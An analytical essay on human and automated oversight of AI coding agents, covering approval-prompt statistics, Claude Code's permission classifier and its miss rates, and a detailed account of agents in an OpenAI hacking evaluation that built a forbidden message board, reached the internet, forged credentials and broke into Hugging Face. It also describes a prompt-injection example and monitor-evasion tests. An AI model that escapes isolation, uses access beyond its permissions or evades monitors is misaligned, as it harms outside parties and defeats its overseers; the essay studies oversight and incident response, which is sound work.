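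Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, and the association remained. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were also laxer than others about six of the seven types of action. The sample wasn't representative, and the study can't show what caused these differences. But it gives employers little reason to expect that a talk about past incidents will make staff read their approval prompts.

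### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Before starting a large task, Claude Code can present a written plan and wait for approval. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans, but the same users reject only 3% of individual actions.

An agent presents its plan once, before work begins, in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with the result they want. The agent asks for approval of commands during the work, often while the user is doing something else, and judging a command may require technical knowledge that the user doesn't have. Refusing a plan is also easy, since the user can tell the agent what to change and get a new one.

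Many of the rejections behind the 39% figure are presumably requests for a different design, so it doesn't show that users catch danger in plans. Even a sound plan can lead to a destructive command later. Other evidence also suggests that people mostly check whether the agent is doing the right task. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% chose the option that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% chose the option that it was about to run a risky or destructive command. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 18,000 recorded sessions from public software projects. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its output in about 46%, often by correcting it or reporting that something had failed.

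So users of coding agents take an active part in oversight. They review well when judging whether the work matches what they wanted, which they know better than anyone, but badly when they have to work out, many times an hour, what a line of code will do to a computer. An organisation with limited human attention would therefore do better to focus it on plans, limits set in advance and finished results.

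### Harm in manual and automatic sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automatic mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a live customer database. Unrequested harm at this level or worse occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode.

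Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed before the agent did anything. Anthropic advises people to manually review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers use. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. The groups also differ in experience. The Decoder, citing earlier Anthropic data, reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users do so more often. Experienced users might also give clearer instructions.

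The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, perhaps because automatic sessions run longer, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones. Manual approval would then look slightly safer, as it would whenever the system flags automatic sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. The comparison gives no sign that automatic mode is worse, but showing that it is better would require randomly assigning users to a mode.

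### When the classifier fails

Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without any check, because these actions do little harm or are easy to undo. A classifier reviews most other actions in two stages. A quick first stage allows the action or passes it to a slower second stage, which reasons about whether the user authorised it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

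In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 17% of the classifier's blocks would be justified. People tend to dismiss alarms that are wrong so often, but the agent receives most of the refusals and usually finds a safer method, so the false alarms do little harm and don't tire users.

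How much the classifier catches depends heavily on the kind of danger:

| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Share of bad actions caught |
|---|---|
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements | 93% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the 1,053 sessions | 89% |
| 52 real cases at Anthropic | 83% |
| 24 actions beyond the user's unstated limits | 46% |

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested automatic permission checkers on deliberately ambiguous tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). For instance, a user asks the agent to delete old test files but doesn't mention that some belong to a colleague. Claude Code's classifier let through 13 of 24 actions that went too far and blocked 19 of 52 that were allowed, which is no better than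 one might get by chance. The checkers in two rival products let through even more of the actions that went too far, 80% and 93%. When Claude Code's classifier checked the same 24 actions repeatedly, it missed between 10 and 16 each time, so its answer to a borderline request can change from one attempt to the next.

The classifier could hardly have avoided most of these errors. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke rules that neither the user's request nor the agent's earlier results had stated. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request giving the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. With that sentence, Claude Code's classifier missed 8% of the actions that broke previously unstated rules, down from 67%, and wrongly blocked 2% of the permitted actions, down from 42%. When the agents had the sentence from the start, they proposed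 no action beyond the limits in 384 runs.

A person can therefore contribute more with one sentence at the beginning than with many approvals later. The difficulty is getting people to write it. The researchers took their sentences from the answer key, and ordinary users may not think of the colleague's files. In Yan's experiment, another 35 participants could set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions later. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people with no standing rules. Limits for a single task may be easier to commit to than a rule about all spending, but none of these results shows that users would write good limits.

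The developer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of dangerous commands still got through. He is more worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a downloaded package might contain instructions to fetch an extra tool before running its tests, and that tool might steal the user's data. An outside company tried 720 such attacks on three Claude models in automatic mode, and none succeeded. Willison still wants more independent confirmation and prefers to keep agents away from anything they could damage or leak.

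### Keeping a person for production changes

Anthropic made automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans in August 2026. On 22 October it announced that automatic mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans the next week. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan now start in automatic mode by default, although organisations can turn it off. If the classifier's server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses the action. It prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

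The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Such reviews may have little in common with those in the study where people missed 86% of dangerous commands. An engineer who checks one database change a week, knows the database and expects to find mistakes is much better placed to catch errors than a tester answering a fiftieth prompt. The classifier's 17% miss rate on real cases is also high when an error could destroy customers' data.

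Yan's results suggest that removing routine prompts won't be enough to make people take the remaining ones seriously. In a third group of 44 participants, a model handled safe actions and asked about only ten of the 18, including all seven that went too far. These participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among people who decided on all 18. Both groups saw equally neutral wording, so the people with fewer prompts had little indication that the actions they were asked about deserved more care.

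Better information might help more than fewer prompts. *Shall We Approve?* tests a system that runs each command in a copy of the project, records what the command does there and gives the record to an AI reviewer. Reviewers that saw only the text of a command blocked both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts, whereas this system blocked only 1% of the harmless ones. A human reviewer could use the same record, since "this will delete 40,000 customer accounts" is a much clearer trigger than the command itself. However, production systems are harder to copy than a programmer's project, so the method will probably be hardest to use for the changes that most need a careful human check.

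## AI developers' staff responding to alerts about their own agents

A user of Claude Code usually judges one command at a time, while staff at an AI company may have to decide whether to stop a whole run, with many agents working at once, after an alert that shows only a small part of what the agents have done. In the best-documented example, from the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data.

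The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they left each other messages on an internal server, got onto the internet and searched for the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's live systems. By then, OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times.

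### What staff saw and what they did

| Date | What reached staff | What they did | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Those who led the July response didn't know what it meant | Recognising |
| 27 June | A security tool reported agents probing the research network | On-call staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and advised that it need not stop | Deciding |
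| 5 July | An alert came after heavy agent activity had brought the server down | Staff opened a security incident and rebuilt the server; evaluations resumed on 7 July | Recognising |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Recognising |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later | Acting in time |

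An OpenAI team saw forbidden activity in late May, but OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told. In a control room, the operator who hears the horn also opens the valve, whereas at OpenAI one group saw the activity and another had to make a decision almost six weeks later. The response therefore also depended on the first group informing the second. If each of the four steps succeeds 95% of the time, the overall response rate is 81%, but it falls to about 41% if the message gets through only half the time.

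The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend. Staff advised that the run could continue even though they had noticed the alert, identified the evaluation that caused it and learned that its agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route into the network.

The on-call staff had some excuse. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a responder would expect behaviour that looks like hacking, and nobody outside the company had yet come to harm. OpenAI has since begun to write down which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which suggests that staff had relied largely on their own judgment. Ward nurses make a similar mistake when they don't call the emergency team because they feel the patient is under control.

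By the usual standards of computer security, the response on 5 July was quick. Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. But the repairs did not stop the agents from looking for another way out. On-call staff had identified the message board on 27 June, but its existence and significance were "not apparent" to the leaders of the July response. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC the agents regained internet access.

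The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including some belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI linked the alert to ExploitGym only later, so staff probably spent part of that time working out what they needed to stop. The published timeline doesn't show how much of the delay was due to hesitation.

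Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, which differ slightly. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". "Should have" seems right for 27 June, when staff already knew that the agents had built themselves a forbidden channel and stopping one evaluation would have caused little disruption.

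Five occasions are too few to estimate a response rate, and they aren't a fair sample. They are public because a break-in followed. OpenAI doesn't report how many other alerts its staff received that summer, or how many they handled well.

### The monitors that weren't running

OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 8 and 18 July, when the agents got into Hugging Face. Staff had nothing to notice during those days, so the process failed before it reached a person.

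OpenAI had a tool that might have warned its staff, but it wasn't using it in these evaluations. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a second model can check it for signs of trouble. OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its internal coding work. It says its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

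That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked password and that this was "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the estimate partly reflects how well the monitoring detects behaviour it had been adjusted to recognise. Future agents may misbehave differently, or write less about it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work at Anthropic, in which a model's written reasoning did not always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

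A page also isn't a response. On 27 June staff had an alert two weeks before the break-in, and they let the run continue.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It has also added classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that these add roughly 20% to computing costs. Tarre's (2026) *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* reports that in March the company's monitor for coding agents reviewed sessions after they had ended. Such a review can find misconduct, but it comes too late to stop the session.

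### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

Under OpenAI's new procedure, the monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, it pages people at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

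The second limit changes the default action when the people in charge can't decide what to do. Previously, a run continued unless somebody decided to stop it, but under the new rule it stops unless somebody can show that the alarm is false.

If the rule had applied on 19 July, staff would have had to pause the agents' runs by 12:33. According to the timeline, the agents began reading the stored secrets at around 14:43, more than two hours later. But staff would first have had to find the right runs. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task. Without such tools, a responder who can't identify the run within half an hour would have to stop a great many runs.

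The alert on 27 June is a harder test of the rule. Staff confirmed that agents were probing the network, so they could not have dismissed the alert as a malfunction. But they could have called it a false positive by arguing that a hacking test is bound to produce such behaviour. The rule would have worked that day only if the alert had counted as severe, and if "false positive" meant that the agents had stayed within their limits, rather than that somebody could think of an innocent explanation.

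An agent can also do a lot in thirty minutes. At 04:35 on 11 July, one uploaded a file to Hugging Face. Within 29 minutes, working credentials for Hugging Face's live systems were on the message board. If the first alert had come with that upload and both time limits had run out, the pause would have come about half an hour after the theft. It would still have cut short an intrusion that went on for almost two more days.

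### When a pause is worth its cost

Whether to pause depends on how likely harm is and on how the two possible mistakes compare. Let p be the chance that the agents are doing real harm, H the cost of that harm if the run continues, and C the cost of a pause. If a pause would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or

p > C / H

Suppose pausing an evaluation for a day costs $50,000 in idle computers and lost time, and the harm would cost $10 million. Staff should pause if the probability of harm is above 50,000/10,000,000, or 0.5%, so they should pause even if they are 99% sure nothing is wrong. If a pause would prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 1%.

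People seldom reason like this under pressure. A responder who stops a run only when danger seems more likely than not is acting as if a pause cost $5 million here, half as much as the harm. The new default brings responders' behaviour closer to the formula without requiring them to do the calculation during an alert.

H is easy to underestimate because it includes the developer's own losses. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Stopping ExploitGym in June would have disrupted the company's work far less.

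The formula doesn't say whether staff should use the 30 minutes or pause at once. Investigating first saves an unnecessary pause if the alarm is false, but allows more harm if it is real. Let h be the harm that the agents could do in those 30 minutes, and q the chance that staff can clear a false alarm in that time. Investigating first is better when

p × h < (1 − p) × q × C

If h is $200,000, q is 80% and C is still $50,000, the two sides are equal when p is about 17%. When an alert is more likely than that to be real, staff should pause the agents immediately and investigate afterwards. A single 30-minute limit for all severe alerts is easier to remember and drill, but it lets agents keep running for up to half an hour when the evidence is already strong enough to justify pausing them.

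### False alarms and the pressure to clear them

The rule will cause unnecessary pauses. Suppose staff get 100 severe alerts in ten weeks, one of which is real, and clear 80% of the false ones in time. They would then pause about 20 harmless runs, at a cost of about $1 million. If they also stop the dangerous run, they prevent $10 million of harm, so the pauses are well worth their cost.

Staff, however, will see research teams lose a day's work about twice a week for no visible reason, and may never have seen a real case. This would have made them reluctant to stop a run under the old default, and it gives them a reason to declare alarms false under the new one. The rule requires them to determine this "conclusively", but the same tired engineers judge whether the evidence is conclusive. Managers could have a second team re-examine a sample of cleared alerts to check these judgments and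 estimate how often staff cleared a real one.

Better filtering would page staff less often. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers before the human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews its behaviour, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. If each layer passes on only what it flags as suspicious, the layers can remove most false alarms. They can also remove real alarms, and small losses at each layer add up, as they do across the four steps of a human response.

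OpenAI's August accounts describe the 30-minute rule but give no results for it, which is unsurprising because the procedure is only weeks old. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how many severe alerts there have been, how many of them staff answered, how many staff declared false within the limit, and how many of those later turned out to be real. The last figure is the most important, because a team that answered every alert in two minutes and declared them all false would look excellent on the other three.

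### Stopping without a person

OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". As a step towards this, it is working on a way to terminate an evaluation if the people paged don't respond.

This intermediate step would fix the failures in which nobody answers the page. If staff answer 90% of pages in time and pause the run in 90% of the answered cases where the danger is real, they stop 81% of the dangerous runs that cause a page. If the system also terminates the run whenever nobody answers, the figure rises to 91%. In the remaining 9%, somebody answers but wrongly clears the alert, as staff arguably did on 27 June.

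A fully automatic stop removes those too, just as an autopilot that flies collision-avoidance commands removes the pilot's hesitation, but it also pauses the agent for every false alarm. Pausing after all 100 alerts in the example would cost $5 million. Leaving the decision to staff would cost about $1 million in needless pauses, plus $10 million times the chance that they dismiss the one real alert. Using staff therefore costs less only if that chance is below 40%.

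Ward staff in Melbourne failed to make 43% of the emergency calls they should have, and untrained testers approved 86% of a coding agent's dangerous commands. Neither group worked under a rule that made stopping the default, so OpenAI's staff may do much better. But these figures don't support assuming that a human check generally improves the result. The case for stopping agents automatically is strong in evaluations, where a mistaken pause loses only time, but weaker when an agent is halfway through changing a system that customers depend on.

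*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the work differently. It proposes that automated circuit breakers handle accidental losses of control, and that people take graduated measures against an AI system acting as an adversary. The two cases can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's agents were only trying to pass a test, but they worked around controls, forged credentials and continued for weeks. A circuit breaker that waited for someone to classify their behavior would have acted too late.

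Stopping a run also takes more than one action. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that no single switch can turn off an AI system spread over many computers. In the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but it then found another version and shut that down on 29 July. Customers who build on OpenAI's models face a smaller version of the problem. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the request doesn't undo the action.

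Some products and proposals try to make stopping simpler. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one session, one agent or a whole company's account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop by default unless somebody renewed their authorisation. The think tank said that existing versions would need protection against determined tampering.

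Staff can respond only to dangers that the monitor catches. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of them every time, caught eight every time and caught the other 12 on some runs. These counts imply that an average run caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks, so staff who paused the agent after every alert would still have let through more than half. Monitors may catch a larger share of what agents do now, because Anthropic designed these attacks specially for the test, whereas OpenAI's agents made little effort to hide from people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

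### Who may stop a run

At OpenAI, the people paged for a severe alert may end the experiment themselves. In August the company said it would also define more clearly which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that these roles had not been clear enough. An on-call engineer who isn't sure they have the authority to stop a colleague's evaluation has a good reason to conclude that stopping "isn't required".

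The authority to restart evaluations is just as important. On 7 July staff restarted them after fixing the flaw they knew about, and the agents found another within about a day. Keeping evaluations paused by default until someone showed that the flaw was fixed and that the agents' behaviour had changed might have prevented the break-in.

More senior people make decisions about whole models. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, assesses the risks and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urges OpenAI to end the leadership's power to override the group. It also urges Anthropic to restore the earlier commitments to pause that it weakened in the third version of its safety policy. Such commitments don't determine whether a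 developer's engineers have clear authority to stop a single run.

Outsiders know much less about the engineers' authority at other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) found that several developers had published no plan for controlling AI systems inside the company. One of them had nevertheless said in a survey that it had emergency controls and was ready to monitor its systems internally. A company may have a plan but keep the details private so that attackers, or its own models, can't study them. However, outsiders can't give a company credit for a plan they haven't seen, and OpenAI's experience shows that having people on call doesn't guarantee that they will stop a run.

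*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that both technical staff and leadership should be able to trigger an emergency pause, and that staff should have protected channels for reporting concerns and formally dissenting. If an engineer and a manager would each stop a real danger 60% of the time, and they judge it independently, at least one of them would stop it 84% of the time. If the manager hears only the engineer's reassuring summary, the manager's review adds very little. The leaders of the July response would have needed the information from late May and 27 June before their authority could help.

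### Plans and exercises

An outside emergency service has an even harder decision than the on-call engineer, because it may not know when an incident at an AI company concerns it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by the American think tank RAND, found that developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating risks and no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. RAND also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, which makes an early trigger more valuable than a forceful response later.

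*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) draws on China's emergency management system, which since the early 2000s has assigned responsibilities in advance under a scheme called "One Plan, Three Systems". The paper focuses on preventing catastrophes, which it compares to building codes that stop fires from starting, rather than fire escapes. In July, OpenAI needed both prevention and response. Stronger isolation might have contained the agents, but once they got out, the damage depended on how soon somebody stopped them.

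In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours talking through an imagined attack involving an AI system. A second exercise followed that September, and in January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents.

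These exercises can reveal that two organisations each expect the other to make the first call. OpenAI's leaders might have learned from one that they had no reliable way of hearing what on-call staff knew. But like other announced drills, the exercises don't test whether staff would recognise an emergency or interrupt a colleague's work. The CISA exercises produced advice but no response rates, and RAND's and Gruetzemacher's work consists of analysis and proposals, so none of it shows how often a team would stop a real run in time.

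OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its security controls work, and it tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It could use the same recordings to test its staff. For example, it could send the alert of 27 June, with the names and dates changed, through the ordinary paging system at an unannounced hour. Managers could then record who answered, what they concluded and whether the run stopped within 30 minutes. The test would also need a few equally alarming alerts about harmless activity, because otherwise staff could pass by pausing everything.

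One such test a month would take little effort, but a team that passed all 12 in a year could still have a true failure rate of up to 22%. Passing every weekly test for a year would lower that limit to about 6%.
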